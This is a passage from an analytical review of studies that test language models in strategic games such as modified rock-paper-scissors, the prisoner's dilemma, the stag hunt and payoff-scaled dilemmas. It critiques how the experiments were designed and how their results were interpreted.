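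Moving towards Paper can still be sensible. Against an opponent who plays each action a third of the time, Paper earns an average of (3 − 1)/3, or two thirds of a point a round, while Rock loses two thirds and Scissors breaks even. But an opponent who expects Paper should play Scissors, and a player who expects Scissors should play Rock. Since each action is the best reply to some belief, an experimenter can't tell from action frequencies whether a model is following the payoffs without knowing what the model expects its opponent to do.

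People also tend to move towards the larger prize. The best-known evidence comes from the lopsided matching pennies game in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001), where people did this even though their equilibrium mix stayed the same. Foster later gave this game to language models.

In the altered rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium shifts away from the move that can win the largest prize. A model that responds intuitively to the incentives may therefore do the opposite of what equilibrium play requires, and a test that rewards one approach will penalise the other.

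### Why the totals say so little

Georgousis and colleagues write that many models stayed close to uniform play, which left them with scores near zero. But they publish no table of how often each model chose each action, and these counts can't be worked out from the scores. The counts would at least show which way each model moved.

Against an opponent playing the equilibrium, every strategy averages zero, including playing Rock in all 24 rounds. With one outcome worth three times as much, the models' average scores against the equilibrium player ranged from −5.5 to 9.0 across the 48 combinations of set-up and prompt, with an overall mean of 0.8. Luck could easily produce this range, since the score in a single match between a uniform player and an equilibrium player has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points.

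The paper doesn't give the proportions of Rock, Paper and Scissors that the equilibrium player used. If that player mistakenly chose each move one third of the time, a model that always played Paper would have averaged 16 points over 24 rounds. No model came close to 16, so in that case none of them played Paper very often. If the player used the correct proportions, the scores are no evidence of what the models chose.

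Scores also don't separate the two main candidates, a model that plays each action a third of the time and one that plays the new equilibrium. Both would average zero against a uniform opponent and against each other. When two copies of a model play each other, whatever one wins the other loses, so their combined score is zero however they play.

The researchers also take the wider spread of scores after the payoff change as a sign that the change disrupted the models. But tripling one payoff widens the spread even if nobody changes strategy. For two players choosing uniformly at random, the standard deviation of match scores rises from 4.0 to 7.7 points.

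### A predictable opponent

The models could exploit the player with the fixed pattern. The scores against it are consistent with a pattern that contains each action equally often, which would allow a maximum of 24 points under the ordinary stakes and 40 under the tripled ones. The table shows the average score against this player over all eight set-ups, without majority voting.

| Version | Maximum | Asked only for a move | Asked to think step by step |
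|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 14.8 (61% of maximum) | 14.3 (59%) |
| Rock against Paper tripled | 40 | 23.5 (59%) | 23.5 (59%) |
| Rules reversed | 24 | −6.5 (−27%) | 3.6 (15%) |
| Reversed and tripled | 40 | −10.0 (−25%) | 7.2 (18%) |

Tripling the payoff for one outcome raised the models' scores, but they won almost the same share of the available points as before. Georgousis and colleagues suggest that the models scored higher because they combined the opponent's pattern with the new payoffs, but the opponent's pattern alone determines the best move. If a player knows that the opponent will play Rock next, the best reply is Paper whether it earns 1 point or 3.

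A model that repeated its moves from the ordinary game would therefore have scored higher automatically. With majority voting and step-by-step prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21 in both ordinary matches and 35 in both matches where one outcome was worth three times as much. A player who tied the first three rounds and won the other 21 would get those totals.

Reversing the rules had a much larger effect. When asked only for a move, the models did worse than a random player, who would average zero. Against this opponent, the label change caused nearly all of the drop in performance, although Georgousis and colleagues conclude that payoff changes expose stronger limits in reasoning than label changes do.

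The rock-paper-scissors tables seem to be under the right headings, unlike those for the prisoner's dilemma. All the averages in the two versions with ordinary stakes are between -24 and 24 points, while several in the two versions with tripled stakes fall outside that range.

### Playing by the old rules

A score below zero against a predictable opponent suggests that a model is choosing the wrong counters, which is what happens if it applies the usual rules to the reversed game. A model that correctly predicts Rock and plays Paper wins the ordinary game but loses the reversed one. The table shows each model's average score against the fixed pattern.

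| Model | Ordinary, move only | Reversed, move only | Reversed, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.0 | −4.4 | −9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | −12.4 | 18.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 19.6 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.2 | −2.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 19.2 | −7.2 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | −7.4 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | −7.4 | −8.2 |
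| Mistral Large | 20.8 | −12.4 | −6.2 |

When asked to think step by step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from a loss to a score close to its best in the ordinary game. Both versions of Claude Sonnet 4 also improved, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Llama and Mistral still scored below zero. Llama-3-70B had stopped cooperating by default in the prisoner's dilemma when it reasoned first, but step-by-step thinking did not improve the newer Llama model's score in this game.

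Mistral is the most extreme case. With majority voting and the plain prompt, it scored 24 in both ordinary matches against the pattern, winning every round. When the researchers reversed the rules and made one outcome worth three times as much, it scored −40 in both matches, losing every round. Making the same moves in both games would produce exactly these scores. The prompt stated the new rules and the history listed more losses after each round, but neither made Mistral change its strategy.

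Mistral may not have been predicting its opponent. It won the first round of both ordinary matches, before there was any pattern to detect. A model that cycles through Paper, Scissors and Rock would win every round if the opponent's pattern was Rock, Paper, Scissors. The same cycle would tie nearly every round against the player that counters the latest move, which is consistent with Mistral's score of zero in both ordinary matches against that player.

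A low score can also come from a bad prediction. Suppose the opponent cycles through Rock, Paper, Scissors, and a model applies the reversed rules correctly but predicts that the opponent will repeat its last move. After Rock, the model plays Scissors, which now beats Rock. But the opponent plays Paper, which now beats Scissors, so the model loses every round from the second on. In the ordinary game, the same model would tie each of those rounds.

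This could explain DeepSeek R1, which barely beat the pattern under the ordinary rules. It fits models such as Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking less well, since that model scored 19.2 in the ordinary game and so had little trouble anticipating the opponent there. Published moves might not settle the question. After Rock in the pattern above, a model that correctly expects Paper but uses the old rules also plays Scissors, so both kinds of model make the same losing moves. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need to ask the model to predict the opponent's move before each choice.

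The researchers' comprehension score doesn't help because it again counts ties as successes. With majority voting and the plain prompt, Llama got a perfect comprehension score against the player that counters the latest move, but earned zero points against that player in both ordinary matches.

### An opponent with known odds

A model's scores against the programmed players don't clearly show whether it takes the size of the stakes into account. A simple addition would be an opponent that plays Rock 25% of the time, Paper 25% and Scissors 50%, with these proportions stated in the prompt.

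| Your action | Average payoff, ordinary game | Average payoff, Rock against Paper tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| Paper | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| Scissors | 0 | 0 |

Tripling the payoff changes the best reply from Rock to Paper, although the rules about what beats what stay the same. A model that reasons only "Scissors is common, so play Rock" would therefore score fewer points than it could. Stating how often the opponent plays each move also removes uncertainty about which assumptions the model is using. The experimenter needs both versions because the rule "choose the action with the largest prize" also picks Paper in the tripled game, but gives no reason to favour Rock in the ordinary one.

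### Other studies of the game

An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024), studied games whose only equilibrium requires randomizing. Models did well on famous examples but worse on slightly modified versions, and they improved considerably when they could run code. However, a model that can compute an equilibrium may still choose predictably when it plays.

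*EgoSocialArena* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests of social intelligence, also includes rock-paper-scissors with reversed rules. Its 100 questions about altered situations cover this game as well as physics, traffic rules and etiquette. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74 per cent on these questions and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 37 per cent. The paper gives only each model's overall score, so it isn't clear how well either handled rock-paper-scissors.

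Zheng and colleagues used the game with doubled stakes between Rock and Scissors to test whether models adapt to opponents. Six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, faced two programmed players. The first repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats its previous one, much as people often do. The second repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its previous one beats.

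The models outscored the first player by an average of 14.6 points, compared with 6.3 for people. Against the second player, people finished 24.7 points ahead, while the models finished 15.6 behind. DeepSeek R1 trailed by 52.7 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was the only model to finish ahead.

A default expectation about opponents could produce this contrast. If the second player has just won with Rock, a model that expects it to repeat Rock will play Paper, but the player switches to Scissors and wins again. If the player has just lost with Rock, a model that expects it to switch to Paper will play Scissors and lose to another Rock. A model that treated this player like the first would lose every round that follows a win or loss. Zheng and colleagues' findings suggest that familiar assumptions about an opponent can hurt a model's play as much as familiar assumptions about payoffs,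 though the results don't prove that the models reasoned this way.

More recent models can do much better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-5 and 184 people play 120 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with the ordinary payoffs, 40 against each of three algorithms that reasoned to different depths about the other player. Because models are biased in the conventional game, the actions were renamed J, Q and Z for them. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to its opponent's and outperformed the people. This shows that GPT-5 can read opponents under unfamiliar labels, but because the payoffs were fixed, it can't show whether GPT-5 would also adjust if one outcome became worth three times as much.

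## The same payoffs told as different stories

An experiment that changes only the payoffs still relies on one prompt, and another prompt might have given a different result. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) varied both the payoffs and the prompt. It gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2 four games, each set in five social situations. All three models and their scores are long out of date, but the design is still worth copying.

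### Four games from four numbers

Each game used the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2, in a different arrangement. Snowdrift, also called chicken, is the only game not yet introduced. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other did the shovelling, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. So the best reply is to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. The last column of the table gives the average gain from cooperating instead of defecting when the partner cooperates with probability q.

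| Game | R | T | P | S | Cooperating minus defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | −1 − 4q |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 − 6q |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6q − 1 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 4q |

Swapping R and T turns the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt, and snowdrift into Prisoner's Delight. A player who wants points and thinks its partner cooperates more than one time in six should defect in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift, and cooperate in the stag hunt and Prisoner's Delight.

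The five stories were a summit between two countries, a meeting between two chief executives, a negotiation over environmental rules, a talk between teammates who want the same promotion, and a chat between friends. In every story, the encounter is explicitly one-time, which removes the repeated-game reasons for cooperating that made the earlier stag hunt results hard to interpret. The model had to answer C or D. Each model made 6,000 choices, 300 for each of the 20 combinations.

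### What crossing adds

A crossed design pairs every version of one factor with every version of the other. The earlier stag hunt experiment, for example, combined two sets of payoffs with two sets of action names. The experimenter can then measure, on the same scale, how much choices change when only the payoffs change and when only the story changes. The design also shows whether the effect of the payoffs depends on the story, which changing the payoffs alone can't show.

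Lorè and Heydari published their cooperation rates as charts. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) estimated the rates for two of the stories from those charts.

| Model and story | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Prisoner's Delight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, business | 8.7% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| GPT-3.5, friends | 32.3% | 34.0% | 33.7% | 43.3% |
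| GPT-4, business | 0% | 0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4, friends | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2, business | 3.3% | 14.0% | 56.7% | 86.0% |
| LLaMa-2, friends | 91.3% | 93.0% | 100% | 100% |

Changing the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt raised GPT-4's cooperation by 81.7 percentage points in the business story but by only one point in the friends story. An experimenter who used just one of these stories would conclude either that GPT-4 follows the payoffs closely or that it ignores them, depending on the story. LLaMa-2's cooperation rose by 53.3 points in the business story and 8.7 in the friends story.

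Statisticians call this an interaction. Part of it is a ceiling effect, since GPT-4 had only 1.3 points left to gain in the friends story, so the friends results don't prove that the payoffs had stopped affecting its choices. But the average of GPT-4's two payoff effects, 41 points, doesn't describe the effect in either story.

GPT-3.5 mostly defected whatever the prompt. Even in Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating is the dominant strategy, it cooperated only 19 per cent of the time in the business story. When the researchers asked it to explain a choice to defect in that game, it wrote that 2 points was more than 3.

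### Weighing games against stories

Lorè and Heydari used dominance analysis to compare the influence of games and stories across all 20 combinations. This method measures how much worse a statistical model predicts the choices when it leaves out a particular game or story. A higher score means the game or story had more influence.

| Model | Average score per game | Average score per story |
|---|---|---|
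| GPT-3.5 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4 | 0.158 | 0.049 |
| LLaMa-2 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

The story affected GPT-3.5's choices about three times as much as the game did, and the reverse was true for GPT-4. The researchers concluded that the game also mattered more for LLaMa-2, but this depends on averaging the scores over four games and five stories. Adding the scores instead gives nearly equal totals, 0.225 for games and 0.232 for stories.

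The comparison also depends on which stories the researchers chose. The friends story alone accounts for about two thirds of GPT-4's total story score. If all five stories had been about business, GPT-4 would probably have looked much less sensitive to wording.

Lorè and Heydari thought that LLaMa-2 understood the games better than GPT-4, because GPT-4 treated the four games as only two kinds. Outside the friends story, it mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift and mostly cooperated in the other two. They expected a rational player to play all four games differently. But a player trying to maximize its points should follow GPT-4's pattern if it thinks its partner's chance of cooperating is above one in six. The mixed equilibria they used as a benchmark don't support their expectation either, because each player cooperates one sixth of the time in both snowdrift and the stag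 hunt.

LLaMa-2's intermediate rates may simply reflect more mistakes. In the business story, it defected 14 per cent of the time in Prisoner's Delight, where defecting is never the better reply.

GPT-4 may have used a cruder rule, choosing whichever option offered the largest possible payoff. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024), the journal version of the study, observes that GPT-4 cooperated when R was 10 and defected when T was 10, which is consistent with this rule. The riskier stag hunt described earlier would test it, because stag offers the largest payoff there but hare is risk-dominant.

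When asked to explain its choices, GPT-4 often mistook the other games for the prisoner's dilemma. In one reply it called the stag hunt a classic example of the dilemma, then cooperated because both players would earn 10. This suggests that a model can misidentify a game and still respond to its payoffs. The evidence is slight, because the researchers collected these explanations separately from the choices they counted.

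### Stories that change the goal

Averaged over the three models and four games, cooperation was 44 points higher in the friends story than in the business story. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues treat the two stories as payoff-equivalent, meaning that they have the same actions and payoffs apart from any renaming. To be cautious, they shrink every difference by 30 per cent and report 31 points.

But the stories also gave the models different goals. In the business prompt, the goal was the largest profit for the firm. In the friends prompt, it was whatever was best for the friendship and the player's own values, so a model that cooperated with a friend may have been following its instructions. However, the friends prompt also defined the points as a measure of this benefit, which would mean that a player should still prefer 10 points to 5. Because the prompt supports both interpretations, the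 44-point difference can't be attributed to wording alone.

A wish to maximise the pair's total doesn't explain GPT-4's cooperation well. In this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn a total of 10 points, while a cooperator and a defector earn 12, so a player who cared only about the total and expected its friend to cooperate would defect. GPT-4's explanation stressed trust, shared values and mutual benefit.

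### Newer models, with and without the story

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 much newer models on 1,535 scenarios based on a database of AI risks. Each scenario has the structure of one of six games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their development while a rival faces the same choice. The scenarios describe the outcomes in words rather than numbers.

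The researchers also added the numerical payoffs to the story in one version, and replaced the story with a payoff matrix with actions called A and B in another. The table shows how often both copies of a model cooperated when given only the story and when given only the matrix. The average covers the 14 models tested both ways.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, story | Stag hunt, story | Prisoner's dilemma, matrix | Stag hunt, matrix |
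|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 0% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 8% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 0% | 32% |
| Average | 50% | 59% | 3% | 48% |

On average, mutual cooperation was 9 points higher in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma when the models saw stories, and 45 points higher when they saw matrices. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated less in the stag hunt stories than in the prisoner's dilemma stories. With bare matrices, however, it never cooperated with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma but did so 90 per cent of the time in the stag hunt.

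Each story is used with only one game, so the 98 and 70 per cent figures come from different stories as well as different payoffs. Lorè and Heydari avoided this by using every story with every game. Removing the story also removes reasons to cooperate that aren't in the payoff matrix, such as the danger autonomous weapons pose to civilians. The change in Claude's behaviour may therefore reflect concern for people outside the game more than sensitivity to wording.

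Adding numbers to the story is a smaller change, because the plot and stakes stay the same. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, this lowered the share of outcomes with the highest combined payoff by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The numbers may prompt a model to think about its own score, but they also show exactly how much better one outcome is than another, which the story leaves vague.

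Cobben and colleagues tested the order of the options in a coordination game, where players only need to choose the same action. When the order was fixed, pairs matched 85 per cent of the time. Randomising it lowered this by an average of 10.5 points across 11 models. GPT-4o fell from 69 to 52 per cent, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points. Two players who always choose the first option will match every time if they see the same order, but only half the time if each sees an independently shuffled list. Some of the original matches therefore came from a shared habit of picking the first option, as Foster's models did in matching pennies.

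### One prisoner's dilemma, reworded

Ye, Cao and colleagues (May 2026) tested the effect of wording alone in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They kept the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma at the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0 and changed one part of the prompt at a time.

The first part was the persona, which described the player as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, keeping the meaning the same. They also described the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms. In the moral version, they called the actions "cooperate fairly" and "exploit". They presented the history of play as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

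*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) gives fuller results. For each part, the table shows the largest percentage-point difference in cooperation between any two versions when two copies of a model played each other.

| Part of the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
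| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds when the persona was written as a paragraph and 23.0 per cent when it was written as a bulleted list. With 30 matches for each version, this gap is far too large to be due to chance, but Gemini's shifts of 9.0 and 13.8 points could be.

These shifts are large even compared with the effect of turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. That change shifted cooperation by 82 points for GPT-4 in the business story, 62 for Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking when it played against a copy of itself, and an average of 45 with bare matrices. The comparison is rough because the models and set-ups differ, but the layout of a persona can clearly matter as much as the game. The other two changes had smaller effects, though some were as large as the 8-point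 difference in GPT-3.5's cooperation between the two games in the business story.

Playing against a copy can magnify the effect of wording. Changing the paragraph to a list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points against its copy, but by an average of only 27 points against four programmed opponents. One likely reason is that a bad opening can decide a whole match, as in the earlier stag hunt. DeepSeek, however, was slightly less sensitive to wording against its copy than against the programmed opponents. Experimenters who measure the effect of payoffs in matches between copies should therefore measure the effect of wording in those matches too.

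Some results hold when the wording changes. Akata and colleagues found that their models' main patterns in repeated games held up under several robustness checks. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) found that asking models to reason before answering made their behaviour more consistent across wordings on average, though not in every case.

### Telling a payoff effect from a wording effect

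A payoff effect should count only if it is larger than the variation produced by harmless rewording. A rewording is harmless if it doesn't change the player's goal, what it knows about its partner, or the stakes. Turning a paragraph into a list is harmless in this sense, but replacing a business rival with a friend isn't. It is doubtful whether calling defection "exploit" is harmless. Ye and colleagues say that claims about cooperation should specify how the game was described.

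If each game has its own wording, the payoff effect has to exceed the full difference that wording can make. A crossed design, which uses every wording with both games, can detect a smaller effect because any shift that a wording causes in both games cancels out. Suppose cooperation rates range from 20 to 80 per cent across five wordings, but with each wording the stag hunt rate is 9 to 12 points above the prisoner's dilemma rate. The payoff effect is then small but dependable. If the five differences were 50, 0, 10, −20 and 10 points, the average would be similar, at 10 points, but it would be a poor guide to what the model would do under a sixth wording.

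Dong and colleagues use a model's choices under some wordings to estimate how it responds to payoffs, then try to predict its choices under a wording they omitted. Across seven economic games and decisions, these predictions were often worse than predictions based on the omitted wording itself.

Repeating one prompt many times doesn't reduce the error that comes from relying on a single wording. With 300 runs, a cooperation rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, but that measures only chance variation under that wording. If rates vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 points, the rate for a single prompt is likely to be about 20 points from the average over all wordings. Dividing the same 300 runs among thirty wordings, with ten runs each, would cut the typical error to less than 5 points.

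The order and names of the actions are easier to control, because the experimenter can counterbalance them by using each arrangement equally often. Two orders and two ways of assigning the letters give four prompts for each game. Without counterbalancing, a preference for a position or letter can look like a response to the payoffs. For example, if the prompt lists defection first in the prisoner's dilemma and stag first in the stag hunt, a model that always picks the first option will go from 0 to 100 per cent cooperation regardless of the payoffs. With counterbalancing, it will cooperate half the time in both games.

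Lorè and Heydari listed C first in every game and always used it for cooperation. A preference for the first option or for the letter C could therefore have raised cooperation in all 20 combinations. A constant preference can't explain why GPT-4 played the games differently in the business story, but it may have added to the ceiling effect in the friends story. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* kept the wording fixed within each language, so its comparisons between scales don't have this problem.

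## Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Neutral changes, such as doubling every payoff or adding 5 points to each one, give a player no reason to play differently. If a model's cooperation rate changes anyway, part of the difference between its rates in a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt may also be a reaction to the numbers themselves rather than to the incentives.

### Why the best reply stays the same

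If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating instead of defecting changes a player's average payoff by

q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P)

Multiplying all four payoffs by a positive number λ multiplies the whole expression by λ, which can't change its sign. Adding a constant to all four has no effect, because the constant cancels inside each pair of brackets. The same holds over many rounds, because both λ and the constant cancel in the earlier condition for cooperating with a Grim partner, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

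This prediction holds whatever the player believes about its partner, as long as the new numbers don't change that belief. It also holds for some unselfish goals, such as getting the largest combined score. A neutral change is therefore easier to interpret than a payoff change.

But a model can pass this test without reading the payoffs, since one that always defects will do so at every scale. The three open models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested with rescaled payoffs passed while cooperating in every round. Foster's six models are better evidence that models follow payoffs, because they also responded strongly when only one player's prize grew.

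### Ten sizes of one dilemma

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *More at Stake*, whose latest version is titled *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Two copies of a model play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of rewards, so lower numbers are better. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10.

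The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different multipliers, from 0.01 to 1,000. They wrote the prompts in five languages and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. The latest version reports 10,000 matches and 200,000 decisions by five models. The table shows how often each model cooperated at six of the ten multipliers, and the gap in percentage points between its highest and lowest rates across all ten.

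| Model | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 37.9% | 45.2% | 43.5% | 40.7% | 40.1% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 49.4% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.9% | 41.1% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 69.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 73.4% | 68.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 54.0% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 65.3% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 44.0% | 80.9% | 87.7% | 65.4% | 86.5% | 63.6 |

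Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates. To see how large, Huynh and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among comparable matches 10,000 times. For Claude, fewer than 20 shuffles gave a gap as large as the real one, and for the other four models none did.

Grok's gap is about as large as the biggest effect Georgousis and colleagues found when they turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With English prompts, Grok cooperated 14 per cent of the time at the smallest scale and every time at ten times the original penalties. An experimenter who used larger numbers in one game than in another could mistake a shift like this for evidence that the model follows payoffs. Claude Haiku's gap is small, but it would still cast doubt on a payoff effect of 5 or 10 points in that model.

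Much of the effect was already there in round one, when a model had seen only the instructions and the payoffs. Grok's first moves varied by 76 points across the scales and Claude's by 18. The history of play can't have caused these differences, though it may have enlarged or reduced them in later rounds.

### How the interpretation changed

The paper began as a study of stakes. Its second version reports 1,800 matches and 36,000 decisions by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, in five languages and with payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. It adds a replication with three small open models. From these results, the researchers concluded that higher stakes make language models more cooperative.

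In the second version, the researchers also praised models for reacting to the multiplier, describing those like GPT-4o as essentially rational and those like Mistral as "stubbornly invariant to incentive design". As the multiplier rose from 0.1 to 10, the share of GPT-4o's play that looked like constant defection fell from about 49 to 21 per cent, while Mistral's changed by only a few points. By the standard of best replies, the researchers' judgement is backwards. The incentives had the same structure at every scale, so a rational player had no reason to change, and Mistral was not at fault for staying steady.

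The latest version predicts that play will not change with scale and treats any change as a departure from that prediction. The newer data also fit the original conclusion poorly. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok cooperated more at the largest scale than at the smallest, but Gemini and Qwen cooperated less. Because the models moved in different directions, their average cooperation rate varied by only 15.4 points across the scales, while the typical model's rate varied by 24.9. When the researchers left Grok out, an analysis of average rates found no clear overall effect of scale, but an analysis of individual matches still found one.

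Grok's results are hard to explain by the size of the stakes. Its cooperation rate fell from 87.7 to 65.4 per cent when the multiplier rose from 10 to 100, then recovered to 86.5 per cent at 1,000. The dip at 100 appeared in all five languages. If higher stakes made Grok more cooperative, it should not have cooperated less at 100 than at 10.

### A population that copies success

Huynh and colleagues also compared the models with a standard calculation from evolutionary game theory, which predicts more defection as the payoffs grow. The calculation describes a population of 100 players who each follow one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, or win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good outcome and switches after a bad one.

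From time to time, one player compares its average score with another's and may copy the other's rule. If the other player scores d points a round more at the original scale, the probability of copying is

1 / (1 + e^(−βλd))

where β, set to 0.1, measures how strongly players react to differences in score. For an advantage of 4 points, the probability is 50.1 per cent when λ is 0.01, 59.9 per cent when λ is 1, and 98.2 per cent when λ is 10. At small scales the players copy almost at random, so all four rules remain common. At large scales they nearly always copy the higher scorer, which favours defectors because they exploit unconditional cooperators and gain whenever a more cautious partner makes a mistake.

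If players make the wrong move 5 per cent of the time, the population spends 27 per cent of its time on constant defection when λ is 0.01, 61 per cent when λ is 1 and 97 per cent when λ is 10. By contrast, the share of the five language models' play that most resembled constant defection fell from 43.6 per cent at the smallest scale to 28.3 per cent at the largest.

This contrast can't show that the models played badly, since a language model is not a population of imitators. The calculation is also consistent with the result about best replies. Scale matters in it only because β stays fixed while the scores grow, and dividing β by λ would remove the effect. In another standard calculation, for an infinite population, multiplying the payoffs changes how fast the population evolves but not where it goes. The second version of the paper presents the contrast as falsifying the evolutionary prediction,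 while the latest version presents it as describing two different things.

### Points are not utilities

Standard theory requires the same behaviour at every scale only if the numbers measure utility, or how much the player values each outcome. Points, yen and years in prison may not. Suppose a player in the earlier stag hunt, with R = 6, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, values x points at ln(1 + x), so that each extra point matters less than the last. In the original game, hunting stag is better only if the partner is more than 55 per cent likely to hunt stag too. Dividing every payoff by ten lowers that threshold to 39 per cent. A player who thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare would therefore be following the payoffs if it hunted hare in the original game and stag in the smaller one.

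In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is dominant, so multiplying the payoffs can't change a player's choice through attitudes to risk, but it can if the player has a fixed moral aversion to defecting. Defecting in the game used by Huynh and colleagues reduces a player's penalty by 2λ against a cooperator and 4λ against a defector. A player who feels that defecting is as bad as a penalty of 5 will always cooperate when λ is 1 and always defect when λ is 10. Such a player defects more when the stakes are larger, whereas GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok defected less.

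A player that sometimes makes mistakes might also make fewer of them when more is at stake. It would then more often choose the action it considers better, which could be cooperation if it expects its partner to cooperate in return. GPT-5.4 Nano's fairly steady rise fits this explanation, but Grok's dip at 100 doesn't.

### Stake size in people and older models

People sometimes respond to stakes too. In a 2016 experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues, 162 Japanese students played 30 single-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each game, they had 100, 200 or 400 yen to keep or send to the other player, who would receive double. The students cooperated less as the amount grew. In *Homo-Silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) gave the same choice to three models, now long out of date, simulating about 400 students with each.

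| Model | 100 yen | 200 yen | 400 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.7% | 59.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 56.9% | 60.4% | 64.7% |

Unlike the students, GPT-3.5 and Gemini sent the money more often as the amount grew. GPT-4 hardly changed, and with a slightly reworded prompt it never cooperated in almost 1,200 decisions. Its choices with that prompt didn't vary with the amount at all, which could result from a habit of defecting as easily as from careful calculation.

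Each simulated student played the game with all three amounts in a row, and Polachek and colleagues also found that the models cooperated most in the first game and least in the third, whichever amount came first. They used four of the six possible orders and never put 100 yen second. If cooperation stayed high in the second game and dropped sharply in the third, this design would make the models look less cooperative at 100 yen even if they ignored the amounts. Using all six orders equally often would remove the problem.

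The evidence on people is also mixed. Polachek and colleagues cite a 1968 experiment in which larger stakes led to more defection, along with studies of television game shows that resemble the prisoner's dilemma. Contestants on the British show *Golden Balls* cooperated less when more money was at stake, but stakes made little difference on the American *Friend or Foe?*.

Huynh and colleagues argue that their models were not just imitating people. Human responses to stakes are usually modest and tend to appear when the amounts are large relative to income. Much of the change in the models came at or below the original scale, where the researchers think no person would notice a meaningful difference. That claim is doubtful if the penalties are years in prison, as earlier versions of the paper describe them. A multiplier of 0.01 turns sentences of two, six and ten years into about one, three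 and five weeks, which most people would consider a meaningful difference. At the other extreme, 2,000 and 6,000 years are both far longer than a lifetime. Payoffs in points, with no story attached, would make a cleaner test.

### Small numbers and decimals

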